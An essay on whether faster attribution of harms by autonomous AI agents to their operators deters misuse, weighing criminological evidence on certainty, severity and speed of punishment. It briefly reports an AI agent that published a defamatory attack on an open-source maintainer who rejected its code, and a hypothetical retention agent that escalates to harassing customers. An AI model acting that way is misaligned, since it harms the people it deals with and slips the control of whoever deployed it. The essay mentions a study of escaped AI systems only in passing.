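# Speed of Attribution as a Deterrent to Harm by Autonomous AI Agents

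## What attribution and deterrence mean when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, with little human direction. When an agent defrauds someone or breaks into a server, the victim often cannot find out who set it running. Attribution means linking the harmful act to the agent, then to an account, then to the person or organisation responsible. Some researchers hope that attribution will deter misuse as well as settle individual cases. They reason that fewer people will misuse agents if they expect the harm to be traced back to them, and that a fast trace should discourage more people than a slow one.

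AI agents differ from other AI software only in degree. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues consider a system more agentic if it pursues harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, adapts better to surprises and runs longer without supervision. Of these, supervision matters most for attribution, because a person whose agent runs unsupervised may not be watching when the harm happens.

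A trace usually involves two parties. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task. The vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls, and it keeps records of those calls. There can also be a third party. For example, a firm may build a scheduling assistant on a vendor's model and sell it to customers, who set the tasks. The vendor's records would identify the firm as the account holder, and the firm would have to search its own records to find the customer. Some agents have no vendor, because the operator runs the model on their own machines.

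### From the act to the person

In an invented case, a man opens an account with a vendor under a false name and pays with his cousin's card. He builds an agent that writes to several hundred people on a dating app as "Daniel", an engineer working abroad. On 3 March one of them, a retired teacher, sends "Daniel" $8,000. A week later she goes to the police.

The police start with the act: the messages, the profile and the bank account that received the money. They must first connect the act to a session, a run of model calls that the vendor's records group together. To do that, they must work out that software wrote the messages, which vendor's model produced them, and which of that vendor's many simultaneous sessions was "Daniel". Suppose they manage this on 14 March. Finding the account behind the session is then easy if the vendor still has the log, because vendors normally record an account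 for every call. Finding the person behind the account is slow again. The name is false and the card leads to the cousin, so investigators work through login addresses and phone records and reach the man himself on 2 June.

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that ties agents to verified legal persons. They warn that the person identified may not be the one responsible, because someone can lend or sell an identity to the real operator. Their scheme needs only two links, from action to agent and from agent to legal person, because it binds the agent directly to a person rather than through a vendor's account.

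Investigators of ordinary hacking have long had a similar problem. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates three answers to the question of who is responsible: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A man in Greece has taken over the machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently dined with an intelligence officer. Which answer matters depends on the investigator's goal. Identifying the machine is enough to block the traffic, but a prosecution requires identifying the man in Greece. With an agent, the second answer only partly applies, because nobody typed the message that persuaded the teacher. The man using the agent typed a set of instructions, perhaps weeks before.

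### What the victim sees and what the vendor sees

The teacher has the conversation, but nothing in it identifies the vendor or the account. The vendor has the account and the text of every call, but it cannot observe what the agent did with the text afterwards, so as far as it can tell, "Daniel" might be a novelist drafting love letters. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an observability gap, meaning that neither side can connect the agent to an account from its own observations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, faced this gap in July 2026, when it disclosed an attack on its systems without knowing which model was behind it, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

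Chocron and colleagues rightly argue that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans", because agents use the same networks, accounts and communication services and leave much the same traces. A human con artist on the dating app would also have hidden behind a profile. However, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the further an operator is from an attack, the fewer clues tie them to it, and if two rival states use the same AI to write attack scripts, the scripts are harder to tell apart. Even a fully automated attack leaves other clues, such as motive and who owns the servers involved.

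Harm caused by AI agents differs from harm caused by people in speed, number and intent. The "Daniel" agent can keep hundreds of conversations going at once, so by the time one victim reports, others may have paid. Chocron and colleagues grant that existing methods work for a single incident, in which police combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that investigators can't keep up with many incidents, since each needs its own inquiry across several organisations. They compare the problem with the cataloguing of software flaws, where submissions to the main public list rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. Cataloguing a flaw is a different task from tracing a culprit, so the comparison supports the worry that investigators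 will fall behind but gives little indication of how far.

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a customer-retention agent that is assigned to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. *Signals in the Noise (2026)*, a study of how public information might reveal AI systems that have escaped human control, describes a shift in the investigator's question from "who?" to "what?". Before looking for a culprit, the investigator has to ask whether the agent malfunctioned, was hijacked by an outsider, or was working normally in unusual conditions.

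A real case from early 2026 combines most of these difficulties. An agent called "MJ Rathbun" offered code to Matplotlib, an open-source charting library. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent searched his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy. Shambaugh could see the article and the account that had offered the code, but when the news site The Decoder covered the dispute in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, nobody had claimed responsibility and the agent was still active. The operator came forward in mid-February, but anonymously. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, a later Decoder report, adds that he had rotated the agent between several AI models. If those models came from different vendors, no single vendor held the whole record. He also said he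 had neither commissioned the article nor read it before it appeared, which may be true but is hard to test while he stays anonymous.

Courts need attribution to deal with carelessness as well as malice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that a court cannot begin to assess negligence until it knows which agent acted and who sent it. The paper calls a tie between each AI action and some human principal "thin" identity. It adds that anyone who might face liability for an agent, including people who mean no harm, has a reason to prefer one that is hard to trace.

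### Deterrence and its terms

Deterrence is the prevention of harm by the threat of punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research institute of the US Justice Department, describes it as a theory of choice, in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its drawbacks. A threat can therefore deter only someone who is making a choice. In the dating-app case, that is the man with the vendor account, and the threat works only if he knows about it before he acts and cares about it. An operator whose agent causes harm by accident didn't choose the harm, but he did choose how carefully to set up and monitor the agent, and a threat can influence that choice.

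Criminologists distinguish between general and specific deterrence. General deterrence discourages other people, as when a would-be scammer hears that the man went to prison and decides not to try. Specific deterrence discourages the person punished, as when the man stays off dating apps after his release. Incapacitation instead removes the means of causing harm. When the vendor closes the man's account on 15 March, "Daniel" stops writing, even if the man feels no fear and is already planning to open another account.

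The distinction matters for judging a tracing system because faster tracing lets a vendor close accounts sooner, which would reduce harm even if no operator changed his mind. A fall in scams after a vendor speeds up its traces is therefore weak evidence of deterrence. Nagin's *Deterrence* similarly faults the studies of imprisonment from the 1960s and 1970s, partly because they mixed deterrence with the effect of keeping offenders locked up.

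Three properties of punishment run through the theory. Certainty is the probability that an offender faces punishment, severity is how heavy the punishment is, and celerity is how quickly it follows the crime. In the classical account, as the National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) presents it, a person refrains when the expected cost of punishment exceeds the benefit of the crime. With *p* for the probability of punishment as the person perceives it, *S* for its cost to them and *B* for the expected gain, the condition is

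*p* × *S* > *B*.

Speed does not appear in the formula, but it can have an effect by raising *p*. It can also make *S* weigh more if people care less about penalties that come later. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the National Research Council calls celerity, the speed of punishment, less studied than certainty or severity.

Certainty is itself a product of several probabilities, as Nagin points out: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. For an agent the list is longer. Suppose that half of all victims report, which is roughly the share of ordinary crimes that US victims bring to the police according to the National Research Council. Suppose further, with invented figures, that investigators find the right session in 60% of reported cases, that the vendor can supply the account in 95% of those, that the account leads to the real operator half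 the time, and that 70% of the operators found suffer some penalty. Then

*p* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10.

Ten percent of harmful acts bring a penalty. If tracing never failed, that would rise to 35%. The other 65% would still go unpunished, because victims did not report them or nobody imposed a penalty.

Tracing time also differs from sanction delay, which is the delay that celerity describes. Tracing time runs from the harmful act to the identification of the responsible account or operator, while sanction delay runs from the act to the punishment or other consequence. In the invented case, the tracing time is 11 days to the account and 91 days to the man, so anyone who quotes a tracing time should say which identification it runs to. If a court sentences him on 3 February of the next year, the sanction delay is 337 days. If investigators had identified him on the day the teacher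 reported, and the court had then taken just as long, the sentence would have come after 253 days, only a quarter sooner. That total includes the week before she reported, which no tracing system could have removed. The vendor, by contrast, closed the account one day after identifying it. For consequences that a vendor can impose by itself, tracing time makes up nearly all of the delay.

### Where the proposal comes from

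People hoped to deter attacks through better tracing before there were AI agents. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) argues against calls to redesign the internet so that every packet of data would link to a person, which was meant to improve investigations and so deter attacks. Clark and Landau considered the gravest threat to the United States to be data theft by attackers in other jurisdictions who worked through chains of hijacked machines, and they found few occasions on which identifying an individual would help.

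Shavit and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. Their white paper includes "attributability" as one of seven practices, as a fallback for cases where the harm can't be prevented at the level of the user or the deploying company. For example, they suggest that a criminal who uses an agent to scam a third party might still be deterred by "making it likely" that an investigation would lead to the user. (Their "user", who starts the agent and gives it goals, is the operator here.) They suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, somewhat like a business registration, with information about the person behind it. Identification could stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but the other party to a financial transaction or an exchange of private data could insist on it before dealing with the agent.

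They acknowledged that the proposal has limits. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers, and some victims never get the chance to ask for one, for instance when an agent helps a hacker develop an attack. The proposal rests on a broader principle in the same paper, that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

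Shavit and colleagues base their argument on attribution being "likely". In their passage on attributability, they set no time limit and make no claim about speed. Other sources make the case for speed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that attribution now takes months or years, but that with AI's help it could come while the public is still angry and before obstacles such as extradition grow. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to resolve requests quickly, mainly for incapacitation, so that someone can stop the agent, and secondarily for deterrence.

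Together, these arguments form a chain in which faster tracing makes consequences more certain or earlier, operators learn of this, and they misuse agents less as a result. Each step can fail even if the others hold. Police may identify the man on the dating app within an hour but be unable to act against him because he lives abroad. They may punish him promptly, but other scammers may never hear of it and carry on. Or the others may hear of it and, instead of giving up the scam, switch to models on their own machines, where no vendor keeps a log.

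## What research on punishment shows about certainty, severity and speed

In 1764 the philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that punishment does more good the sooner it follows a crime, because people then come to see the crime as the cause and the punishment as its inevitable effect. He also argued that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if offenders can be sure of it. Research supports certainty much better than speed. Faster tracing of AI agents seems to serve both aims, but speed doesn't guarantee certainty, since investigators can be quick in the few cases they solve, or slow and still solve nearly all of them.

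In 1968 the economist Gary Becker created a formal model of deterrence that left out the speed of punishment. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes the model as one in which a person compares the expected return from crime, given the risk of getting caught, with the return from obeying the law. The model implies that a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly.

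Theory doesn't settle whether faster sanctions deter better. They would if people cared less about later penalties, but people may not. Nagin notes that anyone would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but that someone facing prison may quite rationally want to get it over with. *Dreading delayed punishment* (Jaynes and Wilson, 2022) similarly suggests that people prefer immediate sanctions to delayed ones. If waiting for punishment is unpleasant in itself, a delay could make the threat worse and so deter more.

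### The chance of getting caught

Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences. He considers criminologists' usual summary, that certainty matters more than severity, too loose because nearly all the evidence concerns arrest, which is only one of the steps between a crime and its punishment. The studies of policing and perceived risk do not address whether sending a larger share of convicted people to prison would deter anyone. NIJ goes further and reports no evidence that deterrence increases with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment.

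In the chain of probabilities worked out earlier for agents, a 10% improvement at any stage raises the overall risk of a penalty by 10%, whether investigators get better at finding the session or courts get better at convicting. But Nagin points out that equal changes at different stages need not deter equally. The evidence gives more reason to work on identifying operators than on convicting a larger share of those already identified.

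The best evidence on how the risk of being caught affects crime comes from sudden changes in police numbers that were not caused by crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the Mall reportedly grew by half during terror alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. In one experiment, Minneapolis police roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar spots.

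These studies mostly concern police whom an offender can see before acting, which limits their support for the argument about tracing. Nagin calls officers in this role "sentinels" and thinks this is the main way police deter crime. He calls officers who catch people after a crime "apprehension agents", and finds little strong evidence that their work deters crime, as distinct from preventing it by locking up offenders. He also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of capture much.

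Tracing an agent is the second kind of work, since it starts after the harm. The Danish case is another reason for caution, because fraud depended less on visible police there, and the dating-app scam is a fraud. A vendor that visibly checked customers before letting them run an agent would be closer to a sentinel, so the strongest research on certainty would support those checks more than tracing agents after harm.

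### Whether severity can be ignored

Some political scientists object that certainty alone can't deter crime. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, start from Becker's theory, which multiplies the chances of arrest and conviction by the severity of the sentence. Suppose police arrest 40% of offenders, courts convict half of those arrested, and a convicted offender serves ten years. The expected punishment is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years in prison. If any of the three numbers is zero, the expected punishment is also zero, so even certain arrest shouldn't deter anyone if no punishment follows.

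One paper attributes the weak findings on severity to statistical models that add the three factors together instead of multiplying them. It surveys 39 analyses from 33 published studies, and 28 of them fit this explanation. Additive models almost never found an effect of severity, while multiplicative models usually did.

The logical point is right, but the survey supports it less well than it appears to. Nagin explains that many early studies could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment, and multiplying the factors does not solve that problem. The measure that Mendes and McDonald derive is also a problem because it divides total time served by the number of offences, which is the numerator of the crime rate they want to explain. If the police overcount offences in some places, those places will show more crime and less punishment per crime,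 even if punishment has no effect.

Nagin answers the objection by arguing that a punishment has to be unpleasant but needn't be harsh. He cites a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, in which an imminent threat of a short jail term worked very well. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that the name refers to the punishment rather than its certainty.

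Longer sentences add much less deterrence. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Helland and Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among them than among similar people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one. The law did deter, but the effect was small for so severe a penalty. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson found that young men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher on average once they reached that age, but she found no convincing sign that they offended less.

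Severity seems to matter a good deal when penalties are near zero and little once sentences are long. Penalties for misusing an agent are often near zero. A scammer who opens a new account the same afternoon the vendor closes his old one loses only a few hours. Nagin also suggests that arrest deters partly because friends, family and employers find out, which is not a risk for an operator known only by a username. The objection that certain punishment must also be somewhat severe to deter is therefore stronger for agent misuse than for burglary, where arrest already has serious consequences.

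### Court delays and crime in England and Wales

Few researchers have measured certainty, severity and speed together. Abramovaite and colleagues did so for theft, burglary and violence in the 41 police areas of England and Wales outside London from 1994 to 2008. They measured certainty by the detection rate, which is the share of recorded crimes that police solve. They measured severity by the average prison sentence, and speed by the average number of days from the offence to the end of the court case, which was 104 for theft.

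They related each year's crime to the previous year's detection rate, sentences and waits because they assumed that offenders take time to notice a change. One version of the analysis follows each area over time, so that permanent differences between areas such as Cumbria and Kent don't affect the results. A rise in crime can also lower the detection rate by stretching the police, so another version predicts detection partly from police budgets, which a national formula sets without direct reference to recorded crime.

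The table gives the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1% rise in each factor. Where it gives two numbers, they come from the two versions.

| Factor | Theft | Burglary | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | −0.22 to −0.29 | −0.15 to −0.17 | no significant effect |
| Average sentence | no significant effect | −0.17 to −0.19 | no significant effect |
| Waiting time | 0.05 to 0.07 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

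Speed therefore matters only a little for theft. If the relationship held for large changes, halving the wait from 104 days to 52 would reduce theft by 3% to 5%, about as much as raising the detection rate from its average of 22% to 26%. The analysis also bears on the dispute over severity, because Abramovaite and colleagues put their variables in logarithms, which builds in the multiplication that Mendes and McDonald ask for. They still found that longer sentences went with less crime only for burglary.

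Even the small effect on theft may be incapacitation rather than deterrence, because when courts deal with thieves sooner, some go to prison sooner and can't steal. Abramovaite and colleagues treat differences in waiting time as more or less accidental, since many delays come from court administration or absent witnesses. But a rise in crime can also lengthen waits, and using the previous year's figures only partly removes that problem. They also tested three factors against three crimes, so one of the nine results might well have appeared by chance. The theft result held up after a correction for this, but the correction was lenient, accepting a false discovery rate of 15%.

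Other studies of real courts and police disagree about the effect of speed. Abramovaite and colleagues mention research in Dallas in which people arrested sooner reoffended less, though the difference faded after 30 days. They also mention research on drunk drivers in New York State that found no effect of speed. In Italy, regions with slower courts had more crime. A Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. In Denmark, young offenders who went to prison sooner after being charged reoffended more, perhaps because they were younger when they came out.

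### Speeding tickets sent early and late

The cleanest test of the speed of punishment comes from *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), which uses data from five traffic cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague. The cameras record every passing car, speeding or not, so Dušek and Traxler could follow the same cars before and after a ticket arrived. The offences were minor, with a fine of about $40.

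When the system started in 2014, the town had to wait for police approval of each camera, and then its staff fell far behind. About 14,250 tickets were delayed by anywhere from a day to more than three months, for reasons unrelated to the driver. Later, Dušek and Traxler had the town's software randomize the order in which staff handled offences. Of about 11,250 tickets in this period, a random group went out within four days, and most of the others followed within a few weeks.

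After drivers received a ticket, the share of their rides above the speed limit fell immediately by 34% to 44% and stayed lower for the 24 weeks that the researchers tracked. The ticket's delay made no consistent difference to the size of the fall. In the backlog period, drivers who received tickets one, two or three months late slowed down as much as drivers who received them within four weeks. The few very prompt tickets in that period seemed to work slightly better, but this result did not hold up under further checks, and it did not appear in the randomised period, when many more tickets were very prompt.

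Delay did affect whether people paid. Drivers normally paid about 72% of fines on time. When the ticket was more than four weeks late, that rate fell by 7% to 9%, or five to seven percentage points. There was also some evidence that sending tickets within two days raised the on-time rate by 3% to 6%.

Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what drivers learn from a ticket. Whenever it arrives, they learn that the cameras work and that speeding costs money. But drivers whose ticket arrives three months late may also infer that the office is disorganised and might never chase the money, which would make the fine safe to ignore.

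Experts predicted the effect on payment but not the effect on speeding. Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars who had published on crime, and 48% said swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, though many admitted they knew of little or no evidence. They told the scholars that a ticket sent after one to two weeks cut the speeding rate by ten percentage points. On average, the scholars predicted a cut of nearly 16 points for a prompt ticket and under seven for one that was four to eight weeks late.

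Drivers who got their tickets sooner did spend fewer weeks driving fast, because they slowed down when the ticket arrived. By the fourteenth week after the offence, when everyone had a ticket, the groups drove alike.

Dušek and Traxler came to the opposite conclusion in an early draft, *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence* (2015). They reported that tickets were more than twice as effective if drivers received them within a month. A ticket that arrived within two weeks appeared to cut the probability of speeding by 18 percentage points, compared with seven for one that took more than eight weeks.

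The most likely reason for the difference is a flaw in the draft's comparison. The draft compared each car's rides in the four weeks before the ticket arrived with its rides in the 12 weeks after. Those four weeks included the offence only if the ticket came quickly, which made promptly ticketed drivers look unusually fast beforehand and much improved afterwards. This would explain why the apparent advantage of prompt tickets vanished at a delay of four weeks. The 2024 paper leaves out the ride that led to the ticket, looks back over 32 weeks instead of four, and adds the randomised tickets. Dušek and Traxler do not say which change mattered most.

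An intermediate version, *Swiftness of Punishment*, already reported only limited evidence that prompt tickets affect speeding, and Dušek (2026) still presented the same findings as the 2024 paper in a lecture in Hamburg in June 2026. Anyone who cites the traffic cameras as proof that swift punishment deters better is relying on a draft that later versions have replaced.

### Delay in surveys and in the laboratory

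The Czech drivers had already been punished. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001) studied the threat of punishment by asking 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The students' answers varied with how certain and how severe the penalty was, but not with how soon it would come. Severity had less effect on the answers of students who focused more on the present. The students were responding to imagined situations, and some would no doubt act differently in real ones.

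In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2021), Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues gave 296 participants at a Harvard laboratory a real chance to cheat. Participants guessed which card a computer had drawn from a pack of 32, earning ten units (worth a dollar) for a right guess and four for a wrong one. On four occasions they could cheat by looking at the card first. Cheating reduced a donation to charity and carried a 25% risk of detection, which led to a fine of ten units and suspension for a round. Cheating still paid more on average, about 6.5 units a round compared with 4.2 for honest play.

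The researchers varied two delays separately. Cheaters learned whether they had been caught either at once or two rounds later, and any penalty followed that news either at once or after two more rounds. Participants cheated at 38% of opportunities when there was no delay, and at the same rate when there were both delays. They cheated more when there was only one, at 53% when the news was immediate but the penalty late, and 50% when the news was late but the penalty followed at once. If delay simply weakened deterrence, cheating should have been highest with both delays.

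Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a long wait under uncertainty is unpleasant enough to deter, which fits the idea of dread. Their explanation is plausible but does not easily explain all four results, since late news alone had no such effect. The delays also lasted only a few rounds of a 45-minute session. When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, the differences were statistically significant only among women.

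Still, the pattern should worry designers of tracing systems. If a vendor could identify a scammer and notify him within an hour, but the courts took as long as ever, the scammer would get quick news and a late penalty, the combination under which people in the laboratory cheated most. The experiment is too small and artificial to show that faster tracing would backfire in this way, but it does not support the expectation that speeding up one stage alone would deter harm.

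### Hawaii's probation programme

The best-known case for swift punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). Judge Steven Alm started it in 2004 for drug offenders and others at high risk of breaking the terms of their probation. Anyone who failed a drug test or missed an appointment was promptly jailed, typically for several days. An early evaluation by Hawken and Kleiman found less drug use, less crime and less time in prison, and Buckenmaier and colleagues cite an annual saving of about $6,000 per participant.

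As Dušek and Traxler point out, HOPE changed the certainty, severity and speed of punishment all at once. A probationer may have stopped using drugs because jail came quickly or because it came every time, and the evaluation can't separate the two. To isolate speed, a court would have to give two groups the same drug tests and jail terms but delay jail for one group.

Later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce the Hawaiian results, so advocates of swift punishment can no longer point to their main practical success. The failures don't prove that speed is useless, because these programmes, like Hawaii's, changed several things at once.

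### The Danish DNA register

Tracing is mainly meant to make investigators more likely to identify the person behind an act, and none of the studies so far tests that effect. The closest test is *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021), which used a large expansion of Denmark's police DNA register as a natural experiment. According to a passage quoted on the blog *Economics or esoterics?* (2021), the expansion raised an offender's average chance of entering the register from 4% to almost 40%. The researchers could therefore compare similar offenders who differed mainly in whether the police held their DNA.

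A register works much as an agent identifier is supposed to. It can connect a trace left at the scene to a person, and people on the register know this. It does not make punishment more severe or increase the number of police.

Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42% and made police more likely to identify those who did reoffend. Anker and colleagues compared the fall in crime with the rise in detection and estimated that a 1% higher chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that if police solved 21% of a group's crimes instead of 20%, the group would commit at least 10% fewer crimes. The registered offenders were also more likely to find work, enrol in education and live in a stable family, which suggests that many of them gave up crime rather than getting better at hiding it.

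This effect is roughly ten times as large as the one that Abramovaite and colleagues found for theft and burglary, probably largely because the offenders knew their risk had changed. A Dane who has given the police a DNA sample knows that their own risk of being caught has gone up, while a thief in Kent is unlikely to hear that the local detection rate has risen from 22% to 23%. If this explanation is right, operators would respond more to learning that their own agent is traceable than to a published figure on how many incidents vendors solve.

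DNA research also shows that a tracing system can seem to fail because it catches more offenders. In an early draft on American registers, Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders whose DNA was on file returned to prison more often than similar offenders whose DNA was not. She attributed this to police catching more of those who reoffended, which outweighed any deterrence. Larger registers were nevertheless associated with lower crime rates, especially for crimes such as murder, rape and vehicle theft, where police often collect DNA. After agent identifiers are introduced, the number of operators caught could likewise rise while misuse falls. A fair evaluation would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on how many operators are caught, such as surveys of victims.

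The Danish study does not measure the effect of speed, because the register changed how likely identification was but, as far as the estimates show, not how quickly punishment followed. An operator can also exchange their account for someone else's, which an offender cannot do with DNA.

### From drivers and thieves to people who run agents

In the studies of speed, the authorities could usually identify the offender easily. The Říčany cameras had read the number plate before the delay began, probation officers in Hawaii knew whom they were testing, and the English court records cover only cases in which police had found a suspect. These studies therefore measure the effect of delaying punishment for someone the authorities can already identify. With agents, a slow investigation may never identify anyone, because the vendor has deleted its logs or the operator has moved on. Tracing time then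 affects certainty, much as police response time can affect whether officers catch a burglar, so the weak results on sanction delay are not an argument against fast tracing in such cases.

The drivers are most like careless operators. A firm whose customer-retention agent has begun to harass people has a known address, means no great harm and can fix the problem cheaply. It would probably respond to a complaint after three months much as it would to one the next day, though its agent would have harassed more customers by then. Most of the drivers had also chosen to drive at least 14 km/h over the limit, so the comparison isn't limited to accidents. But the camera study covers only people who received tickets. It does not show whether their neighbours slowed down after hearing about the tickets, which is the effect a vendor would need to deter operators it had never caught.

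Research on theft is a better guide to fraud than research on violence, since thieves and fraudsters both want money. Abramovaite and colleagues suggest that this financial motive is why detection and waiting time affected theft but not violence. But a thief's risk depends largely on the local police. Someone running a romance scam from another country may have no idea how quickly a vendor in California traces accounts, and his own police may have no interest in what the vendor finds. NIJ notes that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes even in their own country. Agent operators could be better informed because a vendor can warn every customer, but no study cited here tests whether such warnings work.

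A vendor can monitor its customers much as a court monitors people on probation, and it can suspend them within minutes of a violation, faster than any judge in Hawaii's HOPE program could act. The failure of later programs modeled on HOPE is therefore relevant to vendors, although a suspended customer, unlike a probationer facing jail, can avoid the penalty by signing up with a competitor.

The finding that carries over most easily to AI agents is that early action stops harm early. In the camera data, a ticketed car passed a camera about once a week, and a ticket that came 12 weeks late allowed roughly one extra trip above the limit. The "Daniel" agent writes to several hundred people and can run around the clock, so another 12 weeks could bring dozens of victims. The vendor could prevent this by closing the account.

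## Setting a time limit for tracing

A slow trace does damage in four ways. The operator may give a distant penalty less weight than an immediate one. Evidence disappears, so the chance of catching the operator falls. The agent keeps harming people until someone stops it. Others considering the same scheme see nobody punished and go on believing that it is safe.

These losses build up at different rates. An operator who discounts future penalties cares a little less about them with each week of delay. A log that the vendor deletes after 30 days remains fully useful until then and is then lost entirely. An agent that strikes every morning adds a victim each day. To set a time limit, a designer has to work out which loss becomes serious first.

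### Comparing the threat with the gain

Abramovaite and colleagues add delay to Becker's model by multiplying the punishment by a discount factor. If the chance of punishment also changes with time, the condition for deterrence becomes

*B* < *p*(*t*) × *S* × *d*(*t*).

As before, *B* is the expected gain, *p* the perceived chance of punishment and *S* its cost, which here means the cost if punishment were immediate. *t* is the number of days since the harmful act, so *p*(*t*) is the chance that a trace lasting *t* days ends in punishment. *d*(*t*) is the weight he gives a penalty *t* days away, where 1 means he minds it as much as an immediate one. For now, we assume the penalty follows on the day investigators identify him, so *t* covers both tracing time and sanction delay.

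In an invented example, an operator expects to gain $50,000 from a fraud, and the penalty would cost him $500,000 in fines, lost earnings and time in prison. Investigators have a 30% chance of catching him while the vendor's logs exist, and a 5% chance once the vendor deletes them after 30 days. He discounts at 20% a year, so *d*(*t*) = 1 / 1.2^(*t*/365).

| Day of identification | Logs | *p*(*t*) | *d*(*t*) | Expected cost |
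|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | kept | 0.30 | 0.995 | $149,000 |
| 60 | preserved | 0.30 | 0.970 | $146,000 |
| 60 | deleted | 0.05 | 0.970 | $24,000 |

Waiting fifty more days lowers the expected cost by less than $4,000. Losing the logs lowers it by another $121,000, to less than the gain, so the fraud pays. The deadline for tracing this operator is day 30, and it hardly matters to him whether the trace ends on day 5 or day 29.

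A court could try to make up for delay with a heavier penalty. *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* (Listokin, 2007) proposes raising each sentence according to how late it comes, as interest is added to a debt. At an interest rate of 10%, for example, a fine of $11 in a year is as severe as $10 today. In the invented fraud, a 3% increase would make up for 60 days of discounting. Once the logs are gone, however, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million just to match the gain. Longer sentences seem to add little deterrence, so a heavier penalty is a poor substitute for keeping the evidence.

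In practice a court sentence comes well after identification, and in the dating-app case it came 246 days after. If the gap is the same here, identification on day 10 gives an expected cost of $132,000, and identification on day 60 gives $129,000 if the logs are preserved. Tracing time determines *p*, while the full delay before the sanction determines *d*.

The example unrealistically assumes that evidence vanishes overnight and that the operator knows the odds. It also depends on a heavy penalty. If the penalty were only $100,000, a 30% chance of paying it would mean an expected cost of $30,000, and even an instant trace would not deter the operator.

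### How far ahead offenders look

A discount rate of 20% a year may be much too low for some offenders. In Florida, offending fell by only about 2% at age 18, although the expected time in custody rose by about 230%. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) interprets this using a model in which a person decides each day whether to commit a crime. If young offenders gave a penalty one year away 95% of the weight of an immediate one, the model predicts that their odds of arrest at 18 would fall to about a sixteenth of their previous level.

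The model fits a drop as small as the one Lee and McCrary found only if offenders give a penalty a year away at most 2.2% of the weight they give an immediate one, which means the weight falls by at least 27% with each month of delay. But the estimate is imprecise, and offenders could be more patient than this. Lee and McCrary also acknowledge that offenders may underestimate the risks and penalties they face, which would make them look impatient even if they were not.

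Prisoners in Italy seem to have been far more patient. A pardon in 2006 released more than 20,000 of them on the condition that anyone convicted again would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. People with the same original sentence could therefore face different threats, depending on when they had entered prison. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, measured how much each additional period of threatened prison time reduced reoffending. Later years of the threatened sentence deterred less than earlier ones, which implied that prisoners on average gave a penalty a year away 74% of the weight of an immediate one.

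The figure was 70% for drug offenders and 99% for the best educated. People who can set up an AI agent may be closer to the educated group, but only 3% of the prisoners had completed secondary school, so the 99% estimate is weak evidence about operators in general.

The next table applies these estimates to the invented fraud, with the logs preserved throughout. The last row adds an extreme case, an operator for whom a penalty loses half its weight with every 30 days of delay.

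| Discounting | Expected cost on day 60 | When the cost falls below the $50,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $146,000 | after 6 years |
| Mastrobuoni and Rivers, average | $143,000 | after 3.6 years |
| Lee and McCrary, upper limit from the point estimates | $80,000 | after 105 days |
| Half every 30 days | $37,500 | after 48 days |

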